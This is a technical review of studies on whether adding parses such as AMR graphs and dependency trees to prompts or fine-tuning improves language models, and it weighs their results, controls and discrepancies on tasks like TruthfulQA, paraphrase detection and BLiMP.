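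1. A clause parser splits each sentence into clauses with one verb each. The program replaces relative pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and copies a subject into any clause that lacks one.
2. SPRING, a system trained to convert sentences into AMR and back, turns each clause into a meaning graph.
3. An algorithm searches the graph from its root for verbs that have both a doer and a thing acted on. It cuts the graph at the last such verb it finds, separating that verb and everything below it from the rest.
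4. SPRING writes a short subject-verb-object sentence for each piece. Concepts that only connect events, such as "cause", become words like "so".

Ideally, the sentence about the reporter would come out as "The senator attacked the reporter. The reporter admitted the error."

The paper's main example is a TruthfulQA question about a political leader of Polish and Danzig German ancestry who became prominent in the 2010s for conservative, pro-business views. The question ends "His name is Donald what?" LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered "Donald Trump", but the right answer is the Polish politician Donald Tusk. The program turns the opening phrase about ancestry into a statement about the leader. It then splits the next clause into two sentences, one giving his views and one beginning "So, he gained prominence". It changes the ending to "His first name is Donald. What is his name?" The model answered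 the new version correctly.

The rewriting slightly changes the content by making the leader's views the cause of his prominence and specifying that Donald is a first name, although Fan and colleagues say it adds and removes no clues. A bigger problem is that the new ending doesn't come from the AMR graph. The researchers wrote a special rule for questions of this form because a model that predicts the next token is very likely to continue "Donald" with "Trump". The rule moves "Donald" away from where the answer begins, and that alone might have corrected the answer without any parsing. All four before-and-after examples in the paper originally ended with this kind of "what?". The paper also compares the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, but only for this one question.

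### What the TruthfulQA gain shows

Fan and colleagues ran the whole benchmark on LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, and LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a dialogue-tuned version of its successor. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models scored the answers. The table shows truth multiplied by informativeness, as a percentage.

| Version of the question | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9 | 57.0 |
| Clause splitting only | 30.4 | 57.9 |
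| AMR rewriting only | 36.9 | 58.3 |
| Both | 42.5 | 58.9 |

LLaMA-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness rose by 15.6 points, and AMR rewriting contributed more than clause splitting. The share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 45.0%. Dividing the combined score by that share implies that informativeness also rose, from about 88% to 94%, so the model didn't improve by refusing to answer.

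The chat model improved by only 1.9 points. Its gain in truth alone is 1.2 points in the paper's text but 2.2 in the table, where it rises from 60.6% to 62.8%. The text and table also differ on LLaMA-7B's gain in multiple-choice accuracy (8.2 points against 5.4). Even 2.2 points is only about 18 of the 817 questions, so one would need to rule out chance.

Untangling complicated sentences does not easily explain the large gain for LLaMA-7B, because about 64% of the questions have at most ten tokens. If only the longer questions had benefited, their combined score would have had to rise by about 43 points to produce the overall gain. Scores rose in every length group, and also for single-clause questions, which have little to untangle. The gain is also surprising because Lin and colleagues found that paraphrasing TruthfulQA questions barely changed the scores of the models they tested. LLaMA-7B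 may have been unusually sensitive to wording, or the rewriting may have removed phrases that prompt a familiar falsehood.

The experiment did not test questions simplified by a person or a language model without a parser. Even the partial versions in the table each rely on either the clause parser or AMR. Other methods produced similar gains without using linguistic structure. Inference-Time Intervention, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it answers, scored 43.5 with LLaMA-7B in its developers' own tests. The study is therefore decent evidence that rewriting can help a weak model on TruthfulQA, but poor evidence that the parse caused the improvement.

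### Simplifying without a parser

Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*. They instructed a language model to rewrite questions in five ways, one of which was to remove nested clauses and complex syntax. GPT-4o then answered the rewritten questions. The questions came from 13 datasets, including TruthfulQA, with about 1,050 per dataset.

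The selection of questions favoured rewriting, because GPT-4o had answered each one correctly in its original wording but had failed on one to three of five paraphrases. The researchers used a paraphrase as the starting point. Even so, simplification made almost no difference. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, with 60% of the weight on judged correctness and the rest on textual similarity. The simplified question scored higher than the unsimplified one in 50.1% of cases, and the total scores were 730.1 and 729.2, a difference of about 0.001 per question. Adding detail to the question lowered the total to 639.3.

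Watson and colleagues had found that questions with complex clauses were riskier, but simplifying every question won't necessarily help. Choosing the rewrite separately for each question worked much better. When a learning algorithm chose using 17 features like those in that study, without parse trees, its rewrites beat the unrewritten question 87.5% of the time. But when Cho and colleagues gave such algorithms the benchmarks' original wording, the algorithms learned to leave almost every question alone. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o having memorised the benchmark questions. If so, a gain from rewriting TruthfulQA questions for an older model may not carry over to a newer one that has seen them many times.

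This is not an exact control for Fan and colleagues' method, because the models, questions and scores all differ. A direct test would compare a parser-based rewrite with a plain instruction to simplify, using the same model and questions. Until someone runs that test, the plain instruction is the better first choice for a developer because it is much easier to set up.

### Putting the graph in front of the model

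*Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a large-scale test of adding a parse to the prompt. The method, AMRCoT, runs an AMR parser on the text, writes the graph as a string below the original text in the prompt, and asks the model to carry out the task. The translation prompt, for example, says the model can refer to the AMR if it helps. For paraphrase detection, the prompt contains a graph for each sentence and asks the model to describe what they have in common and how they differ before deciding whether the sentences mean the same thing.

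The researchers chose five tasks that depend on sentence structure, with between 2,449 and 8,034 examples each. On most of them, AMR had helped earlier systems trained to use it. The table gives the results for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The translation score is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Score without AMR | Change with AMR | Outputs improved | Outputs worsened |
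|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 78.3 | −3.0 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| English–German translation | 27.5 | −0.8 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Logical fallacy detection | 55.6 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Biomedical relations | 39.7 | −3.9 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.8 | +0.6 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Only the losses in paraphrase detection and biomedical relations were statistically significant. Four older OpenAI models also did worse with AMR on most tasks.

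Although the average changes were small, AMR changed more than a third of the results in paraphrase detection and turned at least a fifth of GPT-4's otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes may be noise that comes from altering any prompt. Adding the graph only where it helps would avoid these errors, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably identify those cases. They computed 143 features of each input and found only weak correlations with the effect of AMR. The strongest was −0.06, for the number of named entities, and the strongest positive one was 0.04, for the frequency of adjectives. They also trained classifiers to predict which inputs would benefit. When the best classifier predicted that AMR would help, it was right only a quarter of the time, compared with about a tenth for random guessing.

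Idioms were a clearer source of harm. "Her swan song disappointed her fans" means that her final performance disappointed them. But AMR represents "swan song" as a song modified by "swan", so the graph looks more like the one for "bird song". Adding AMR lowered GPT-4's score by 6.6 points on a set of paraphrase questions built around such expressions. A perfect parser would not fix this, because the limitation is in AMR itself.

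### Short passages and long dialogues

*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) reports similar tests on three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained the text, its AMR, or both, along with up to five worked examples.

Adding AMR usually made results worse when the text was short. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model answers questions about a short passage, it lowered Llama 3.1's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 59 to 52 with three worked examples in the prompt. Raut and colleagues report that AMR helped Phi-3 judge whether one sentence follows from another, but the results were mixed. Without examples, Phi-3's average score across the three possible labels rose from 27 to 39, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 67%.

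Dialogue summarization is the best-known exception. With no worked examples in the prompt, adding AMR raised Llama 3.1's similarity score from 66% to 76%. The table gives the same score for all three models.

| Model | Worked examples | Dialogue only | Dialogue and AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 66 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 78 | 79 |
| Phi-3 | 0 | 71 | 70 |
| Phi-3 | 3 | 72 | 70 |
| Mistral | 0 | 76 | 77 |
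| Mistral | 3 | 80 | 77 |

Three worked examples helped Llama 3.1 more than AMR did, and adding AMR to those examples gained only one more point. The large gain may therefore have more to do with the expected form of a summary than with the meaning of the dialogue. The researchers also cut every response at its first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line would have lost the rest of its summary. They do not report how often this happened.

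The similarity score cannot show whether the summaries became more faithful. A separate program turns the model's summary and a human-written one into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Summaries about the same people and events tend to get similar vectors. "The senator attacked the reporter" and "The reporter attacked the senator" would probably score high against each other, although they blame different people. The researchers did not test faithfulness by checking each statement in the summaries against the dialogue, so the rise from 66% to 76% is not evidence of fewer hallucinations.

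### Are parser errors to blame?

A wrong graph from the parser may mislead the model. Researchers usually measure parser quality with Smatch, which finds the best match between two graphs and scores their overlap from 0 to 1. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) puts the best parser at about 0.85 on the current standard dataset. Because Smatch gives credit for partial matches, this score doesn't mean that 85% of the graphs are correct. If a graph had ten parts and each were independently right 85% of the time, only about 20% of graphs would be entirely right. Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but many graphs could still contain errors.

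Bad graphs are also hard to detect. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, had six parsers produce several candidate graphs for each sentence and used disagreement among the candidates as a warning sign. SPRING, the parser that Fan and colleagues used, had the best average score, 0.265 on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding graphs at random and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such warnings to discard some of the worst graphs, but many errors would remain.

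Asking a general language model to write the graph is riskier still. Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 parse 30 sentences and checked the results by hand. Without examples, none of the graphs was fully acceptable. With five examples, about one in ten of GPT-4's graphs was fully acceptable, but still none from the other two models. The models made similar mistakes when they described the events and participants in plain English, so the notation was not the only obstacle. On sentences from the standard dataset, GPT-4 reached a Smatch score of 0.51 even after the researchers repaired its formatting, compared with 0.78 for a trained parser.

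Those models are now three years old, and fine-tuning closes most of the gap. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model to write AMR, and it scored 0.80. Models without such training have been slower to catch up. Kumar and colleagues left language models out of their 2026 comparison because the models parsed substantially worse than dedicated systems.

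Better parsing might not make the method work, though, because there was no sign in one test that parser errors are the main problem. Jin and colleagues found 131 sentences that had both human-made AMR graphs and labels for names, dates and similar expressions. The human-made graphs changed GPT-4's score at identifying these expressions by 0.03 points and the parser's graphs changed it by 1.9, and neither change was significant. The sample is too small to exclude a moderate benefit from correct graphs, and other tasks may depend more on them.

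### Unfamiliar notation and longer prompts

Jin and colleagues give a theoretical reason why even a correct graph may not help. They use an analogy with numbers. Adding "388 + 12" takes a simpler procedure than adding "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", so digits are a better representation for someone who is free to learn either procedure. In the same way, AMR can make a task easier for a system that developers train to use it. But a prompt leaves the model as it is, so the best representation is the one that minimises

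E[δ(h(g(x)), y)],

where x is the text, g converts it into some representation, h is the fixed model, y is the right answer and δ measures the error. A representation can therefore be ideal for linguists and still be worse than ordinary English for a model that learned mostly from ordinary English.

The same information can be harder for models to use in an unfamiliar notation. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave five models a list of relationships among six people and asked questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?" Half the prompts used English words for the names and relationships, and the other half used arbitrary letters. The models answered 95.1% of the questions correctly in English and 79.7% with the letters. Human accuracy also fell, from 85% to 74%. The experiment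 does not measure AMR's effect on accuracy, because AMR is less opaque, with concepts that are mostly English words, and because the letters also added a translation step.

The study also tested understanding a phrase's structure separately from finding the right person. The models were right 95.0% of the time when they had to write a formula such as friend(parent(amber)), but only 79.8% of the time when they had to name the person. Humans did better at naming the person. Jin and colleagues found a similar gap across 50 of GPT-4's paraphrase decisions. GPT-4 was 97% accurate at listing what the two graphs had in common and how they differed, but its verdict matched its own list only 80% of the time. In both cases, the models handled the structure well but made more mistakes in drawing the answer from it, and a parse in the prompt does not help with that step. Reasoning training might, since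 a reasoning version of one of Evelo and colleagues' models had a much smaller gap between the two tasks.

Chudoba, Wiktorski and Alyaev, in *Revisiting Structured Representation Use in LLM*, tested notation more directly. They reran AMRCoT on five newer but mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20B, with 500 examples per task. They then revised the prompt to put the structure in a code block and tell the model to ignore irrelevant context. They used this prompt to compare AMR with triples and Python code, which are both much more common in training data. The table gives the change from a prompt without structure, averaged over the five models.

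| Structure and prompt | Translation | Paraphrase detection | Biomedical relations | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR, original prompt | −3.6 | −1.8 | −5.7 | +1.3 |
| AMR, revised prompt | −0.3 | +0.3 | +6.3 | −3.0 |
| Triples, revised prompt | −0.3 | +2.0 | +13.5 | −0.4 |
| Python code, revised prompt | −0.3 | +1.0 | +12.6 | −1.9 |

Triples and code did better than AMR on the three classification tasks, as expected if familiarity matters. The difference was largest for biomedical relations, where the model has to decide whether a stated interaction between substances is valid, and a triple nearly gives the answer. But the AMR graphs may also have contained more errors than the triples. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the structures, the researchers checked only their syntax, and GPT-4 had written AMR badly in 2023.

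Revising the prompt mattered about as much as the notation. AMR lowered scores on biomedical relations by 5.7 points with the original prompt but raised them by 6.3 with the revised one. Part of the improvement might come from the new instructions alone, because the comparison prompt without structure did not include them. The gains also depended on the model. Under the revised prompt, the scores of gpt-oss-20B, which started with the highest scores on paraphrases and biomedical relations, never changed by more than 2.6 points.

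Describing the parse in words is another way to avoid unfamiliar notation. *SR-LLM* (2025) proposes this for models that receive no extra training, on the grounds that raw structures in prompts are counterproductive. Chudoba and colleagues compared such descriptions with plain triples. The descriptions scored 2.6 to 3.7 points lower on translation and biomedical relations and about the same or better on the other two tasks, so putting a parse into English is not a reliable fix either.

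Prompt length may also contribute. The sentence about the reporter and the senator has nine words, while its AMR graph has six variables, six concepts, five relation labels and twelve brackets, which repeat information already in the sentence. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context helps, which fits the idea that this extra material distracts them. But length cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 gained most from AMR on long dialogues, where the graphs were also long. None of these studies compared a correct graph with an equally long but uninformative one, which would separate the effects of length and content.

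### Parses in prompts for information extraction

Information extraction is a more natural use for a parse, because the desired output is structured. In semantic role labelling, the model marks who did what to whom for each verb. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (2026) found that a language model did this better when its prompt included dependency information, mainly because it kept phrases whole. For example, the model was more likely to mark a long description of a fruit as a single participant instead of splitting it.

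In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Swarup, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five models to extract triples from sentences. They compared a prompt containing only instructions with prompts that added a constituency tree, a dependency tree or semantic role labels. Dependency trees tended to make the triples less repetitive, especially when a sentence expressed several relations. Semantic roles kept them closer to the topic of the sentence. However, the triples also covered less of the reference answers, and coverage fell furthest with semantic roles. The researchers suggest that the models may have filtered out redundant triples or produced valid ones missing from the narrow reference answers, but the models might equally have missed real facts.

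*Lost in Formatting*, by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, reports more than 280 experiments with fine-tuned models. Changing only the output format sometimes shifted extraction scores by over 40%, and no format was best everywhere. Researchers who add a parse and also change the output format could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the parse.

Swarup and colleagues did not measure whether the extracted triples accurately reflected the original sentences, because the available automatic measure was unreliable in their preliminary tests. Accuracy matters when the triples will go into a database that a language model later uses. The triple (reporter, attacked, senator) is concise and on topic, but it reverses who attacked whom. Anyone using parses to fill such a database should check a sample of the triples against the original sentences, with and without the parse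 in the prompt.

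## Fine-tuning an existing model with parses

A model that is given parses only in its prompt has not been trained to use them. Jin and colleagues accepted that AMR might still make a task easier for a system trained to read it, and fine-tuning tests this. Some studies report large gains, but these have mostly shrunk or vanished when researchers compared the fine-tuned models with a well-trained text-only baseline.

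### Adding trees to BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from plain text by filling in hidden words. Researchers then fine-tuned it for tasks such as classifying or labelling sentences. By 2020 they could recover dependency trees from its internal states, so it was unclear whether also supplying the trees would help.

*Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (Sachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attached a graph neural network to BERT that passes information only along the links of a dependency tree. In "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", "admitted" would exchange information directly with "reporter" but not with "senator". The late-fusion version applied this network to BERT's output, while the joint-fusion version fed the tree information into BERT's own layers.

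The table gives their F1 scores for semantic role labelling on news text. F1 combines the share of the system's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

| Source of the trees | Links correct | Late fusion | Joint fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees (BERT alone) | – | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on similar text | 92.7% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
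| Human annotators | – | 90.1 | 91.0 |

Human-made trees raised scores by as much as 3.5 points, but trees from a parser that got almost 93% of the links right added nothing. One possible reason is that the model in that test was trained on human-made trees and had not learned to handle a parser's mistakes. Another is that the human-made trees revealed part of the answer, because PropBank's annotators attached their role labels to phrases in those same trees, which therefore indicate where the labelled phrases begin and end. A parser builds its trees from the sentence alone, which BERT already has as input.

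Results on the other tasks were weaker. Even parse trees annotated by humans did not help BERT recognise names of people, places and organisations. For extracting relations between entities, where only automatic parses were available, late fusion raised the score by 0.3 points and joint fusion lowered it by about 4.5. Developers will have only automatic parses for new text, so the 3.5-point gain is a poor guide to how well the method would work in practice.

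A model can also learn to parse, so that it doesn't need to be given a parse tree when it performs the task. Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, trained BERT to predict the dependency trees of human-annotated English sentences, then fine-tuned it for other tasks. BERT became a good parser, with about 92% of its links correct. But its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9% on paraphrase detection, and from 60.7% to 58.8% on reasoning about social situations.

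BERT improved only on HANS, a test designed so that models relying on shared words fail. For example, "The senator admitted the error" uses only words from the sentence about the reporter, but does not follow from it. Parsing practice raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 53.3% to 56.7%. It lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text, from 67.4% to 64.5%. RoBERTa without parsing practice was well ahead of BERT with it, so the extra pretraining seems to have helped much more than the parsing practice.

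Glavaš and Vulić also ran a control that later studies often lack, in which they trained the model on the same sentences without parse trees. On Turkish questions about cause and effect, multilingual BERT's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.4% when they first trained it to parse Turkish sentences, and to 56.4% when they instead trained it to fill in hidden words in those sentences. In three of the four cases where they ran this control, training on plain text accounted for most of the gain. In the fourth, Chinese questions about cause and effect, it accounted for about half.

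### Low-rank adapters and a grammar penalty

Today's models are far larger than BERT, and updating every parameter is expensive. Most of the later studies therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each of the model's large matrices W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

Suppose W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training then adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, less than 1% as many as in W₀. The correction can't change the matrix in arbitrary ways, but it is enough for many tasks.

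Yadla (2025), in *Syntax-Guided Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, combined LoRA with a penalty for bad grammar. A dependency parser and a phrase-structure grammar give every training sentence s a violation score v(s), and the training procedure minimises

ordinary loss + α × average of v(s) log P(s),

where P(s) is the probability the model gives the sentence and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can reduce the second term by giving less probability to sentences that the parser considers malformed. It never sees a tree itself.

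The original model scored 69.2% on BLiMP. Ordinary LoRA training on the same text raised this to 70.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 70.8%. Yadla's headline gain of 1.6 points includes the 0.9 points from ordinary LoRA, so the penalty itself added only 0.7. The model trained with the penalty averaged 83.4% on general language tasks, slightly below the 83.6% for ordinary LoRA.

The violation score counts low parser confidence and low probability under the grammar as signs of error. A sentence's probability falls as it gets longer, so the penalty can discourage grammatical sentences that are long or unusual. It also doesn't discourage false sentences that are easy to parse.

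### Training on sentences paired with their AMR

To fine-tune a model with AMR, a developer runs a parser over the training set and adds the resulting graph to some of the inputs. The translation task used by Nguyen and colleagues shows the format. The text-only version gives the model an instruction to translate and an English sentence. If the sentence were "The senator attacked the reporter", the target would be "Der Senator griff den Reporter an". The augmented version would have the same target but add this graph to the input:

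```
(a / attack-01
   :arg0 (s / senator)
   :arg1 (p / person
            :arg0-of (r / report-01)))
```

Training then increases log p(y | x, z) instead of log p(y | x), where x is the sentence, z is the graph, and y is the German translation. If graphs help, the model should learn things like the fact that :arg0 usually corresponds to the subject of the German sentence.

*SR-LLM* attributes the failure of earlier prompting experiments to notation that was unfamiliar from the models' training, and suggests that fine-tuning could also teach a model how the structures relate to each task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten tasks at once, with about 10,000 examples for most of them. Half of the examples contained only text, and the other half also contained an AMR graph, a constituency tree or a logical formula. They ran the experiment separately for each notation and mostly reported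 the average.

With structures in the prompt, the model trained on the mixture had an F1 score of 81.0 on paraphrase detection, compared with 68.9 for a model fine-tuned on text alone. It also scored higher on the other nine tasks. Adding structures to the test prompts raised its paraphrase score from 68.7 to 81.0, but lowered the text-trained model's score from 68.9 to 64.1. This suggests that the mixture taught the model to use the structures, or at least to depend on having them in the prompt.

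The researchers also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the mixture. Adding AMR to the test prompts raised its paraphrase score from 74.7 to 84.6. Both scores come from this fine-tuned model, so we can't tell whether it would have beaten the same Llama fine-tuned on text alone.

The data and the training had possible problems. GPT-4o wrote most of the structures, and the published examples contain errors. One review finds nothing interesting in "unfaithful", apparently the film of that name, but its logical formula states that nothing is both interesting and unfaithful. The constituency tree printed with the same review belongs to a different text, about a "warm and winning" performance, though that mistake may be only in the illustration. The researchers also used a single random seed, which determines chance features of a training run such as the order of the examples, and a single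 learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters.

### The rerun with a stronger baseline

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reproduce these gains with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They left out one of the ten tasks, logical fallacies, because they could not reconstruct its artificial training examples. For each condition, they tried several learning rates, kept the one that worked best on held-out data, and trained with five random seeds. A dedicated parser produced the AMR graphs.

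The table compares results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on all tasks together. Scores are F1 except for database queries, which use exact match, and translation, which uses BLEU.

| Task | *SR-LLM*, text only | *SR-LLM*, with structure | Rerun, text only | Rerun, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (SNLI) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrase detection | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
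| Sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| News topics | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Word senses | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Named entities | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Biomedical relations | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

SNLI, in the first row, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the text-only model in *SR-LLM* scored 35.5, barely better than guessing, and adding structure raised the score only to 54.9. Even BERT reaches about 91% accuracy, and the text-only model in the rerun scored 90.9. The rerun's text-only model beat the structure-trained model in *SR-LLM* on seven of the nine tasks. The exceptions were biomedical relations and translation, where the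 gains from structure in *SR-LLM* were fairly small.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to a faulty experimental configuration. They can't identify the fault, because the original code is not public and *SR-LLM* leaves some settings unclear. However, their rerun was not an exact repeat, and it left out a task on which *SR-LLM* reported one of its larger gains, from 26.2 to 36.5. Structure may still help a badly trained model, but fixing the training helps more and needs no parser.

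The statistical tests also give little evidence that AMR makes a difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared two models with and without AMR on nine tasks, training once on all the tasks together and once on each task separately, which makes 36 comparisons. Two differences were significant at the 5% level. Llama did better with AMR on database queries after joint training, and Qwen did better without it on SNLI after separate training. If AMR made no difference, we would expect about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 significant results by chance.

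The reported significance levels are hard to reconcile with the published averages and standard deviations. An ordinary unpaired test on those figures finds different comparisons significant, most clearly two from Qwen's joint training, where AMR scores higher on database queries (61.9 to 59.2) and lower on news topics (91.2 to 92.3). Whichever results are used, neither condition is consistently better. When scores vary by about a point between seeds, five runs per condition can detect differences of roughly 1.5 points or more. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not a 12-point one.

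Only the database query task shows a hint of a pattern. AMR was ahead after joint training in both small models and in a single run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but slightly behind in all three after separate training. For the larger model, AMR was ahead in nine of the 18 comparisons.

### Longer texts and practice with the notation

AMR could still have been useful despite these results, for two reasons. The first is that the tasks may have been too easy. Several text-only scores were above 90, which left little room for improvement, and single sentences may not need much analysis. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer inputs: finding the participants in an event, summarising news articles, answering logic questions about a passage, and judging entailment on examples chosen to fool models. They placed each sentence's graph directly after the sentence.

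AMR beat text in only three of the 16 comparisons and did worse in ten. The two largest differences were on the logic questions, where AMR raised Llama's accuracy from 55.7% to 57.2% under separate training but lowered Qwen's from 70.7% to 68.8% under joint training. The text-only models scored between 44 and 50 on event participants, so they had plenty of room to improve.

The second explanation is that the models still could not read the notation. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues first trained them to write the original sentence from its AMR graph. The models became good at this, with BLEU scores of about 46 against 47.4 for the best specialised system. But after fine-tuning with AMR on the actual tasks, these models still did no better than the text-only models. *SR-LLM* reports that extra training on a gigabyte of text that included AMR, before the usual fine-tuning, turned an average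 gain of 11.6% from AMR into a loss of 1.2%. Unfamiliar notation may explain some of the harm that AMR does in prompts, but it doesn't explain why trained models fail to benefit.

### What the graph adds to the sentence

An AMR parser has no source of information except the sentence, so its graph can help only by making relations easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues devised a probe to measure whether it does. They took 178 sentences and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn each graph into short English statements of its relations. For the sentence about the reporter, such statements might include "The senator attacked the reporter." They then measured how predictable the statements were to the model, using perplexity:

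exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(rᵢ | context, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)],

where r₁ … rₙ are the tokens of the statements. This is the exponential of the average surprisal, so lower values mean that the model finds the statements more predictable. If the graph reveals relations that the model missed in the sentence, adding it to the context should reduce perplexity.

It did, but so did a control that kept the graph's concepts and names as a plain list, such as "season, league, National, Basketball", without the links between them.

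| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and graph | Sentence and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untouched | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, fine-tuned with AMR | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, untouched | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with AMR | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 |

In the models without fine-tuning, the word list produced about 90% of the reduction for Llama and worked better than the graph for Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that formal-looking material makes short factual statements seem more likely, whatever it contains. The list may also help because the statements reuse many of its words.

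The fine-tuned models predicted the statements slightly better with the graph than with the list. The differences of 0.08 or 0.09 are smaller than the variation between seeds, but they don't rule out a small contribution from the relations. Perplexity could also obscure such a contribution, because it averages over every token and only a few tokens show who did what to whom. A more sensitive test would compare the probabilities of "The senator attacked the reporter" and "The reporter attacked the senator", with and without the graph.

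The graphs came from a parser, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study how its errors affected the results. Perfect graphs might work better, as human-annotated trees did for BERT, but a developer using AMR on new questions will not have them.

### Giving the model a separate path for trees

Gao and colleagues keep the tree out of the text altogether. Their method, gated tree cross-attention, adds a side path through which the model can read information about phrases. It uses constituency trees and works as follows:

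1. A parser analyses the input and stores the tree, so that it need not parse the same text again. The stored tree for "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error" would include "the senator" and "The reporter that the senator attacked" as phrases.
2. The system averages the vectors of the tokens in each phrase, then transforms the average with a matrix that depends on the phrase's height in the tree. The lower layers of the model receive small phrases and the higher layers receive larger ones.
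3. At each layer, every token compares its own vector with the phrase vectors and draws most heavily on the ones that match best. A token has no access to phrases that end after it.
4. A gate multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1. The model learns to set it near 0 where the phrases do not help.
5. The system adds 15% of the gated result to the token's vector. In multiple-choice questions, an update mask restricts this to the question and the answer field, so that the tree does not directly alter the vectors of the listed options.

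Averaging discards word order, so "The senator attacked the reporter" and "the reporter attacked the senator" would produce the same vector for the whole clause, apart from differences in capitalization. The side path therefore shows which words belong together, but the model has to infer who attacked whom from the smaller phrases and from its ordinary processing of the sentence.

Training has three stages. The first uses LoRA to adapt the model to multiple-choice questions, with the side path switched off. The second freezes everything except the side path and gradually increases its influence. The third trains the side path and the LoRA matrices together. After the second stage, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on BLiMP had risen to 83.5%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, had fallen to 68.1%. The third stage raised the MMLU score to 71.0% and lowered the BLiMP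 score slightly, to 83.1%. Training in stages worked better on BLiMP than training everything at once, which scored only 80.3%.

The table compares the finished model with the original model and with one trained only with LoRA. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if single sentences are acceptable, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. CLOTH is a fill-in-the-blank test that also supplied training questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

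| Test (Qwen-2.5-7B) | Untouched | Ordinary LoRA | With trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 78.58 | 80.87 | 83.12 |
| CoLA | 59.71 | 53.31 | 56.59 |
| MMLU | 69.98 | 70.12 | 71.02 |
| CLOTH | 74.60 | 83.71 | 83.98 |
| HellaSwag | 61.79 | 62.74 | 63.23 |

Half of the 4.5-point improvement on BLiMP came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the trees added the other 2.25 points. With Llama-3-8B, the trees added 3.9 points. Results were less favourable on CoLA, which also tests grammar. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score, and the trees recovered only about half of the loss. Llama's score rose to 56.7, from 53.6 before fine-tuning. The test set has only 516 sentences, so differences of about three points may be partly noise.

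### Did the trees cause the improvement?

The side path greatly increases the number of trainable parameters. For Qwen, the number rose from about 10 million with LoRA alone to 1.55 billion with the full method. To check whether this extra capacity explained the gain, Gao and colleagues replaced the trees with worse ones.

| Trees supplied to Qwen | BLiMP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| From the best parser | 83.12 | 71.02 |
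| From a weaker parser | 78.25 | 67.33 |
| Random | 74.36 | 64.58 |
| Scrambled | 60.55 | 65.55 |

Extra capacity isn't enough to explain the gain, because the same side path did much worse with bad trees. But the bad trees also pushed the scores below those of the untouched model, so they were not a neutral comparison. A better control would group neighbouring words into blocks of similar size, without using grammar. The weaker parser's trees left the model below ordinary LoRA on both tests, so a developer working with messy or specialised text could easily lose accuracy by adding this method.

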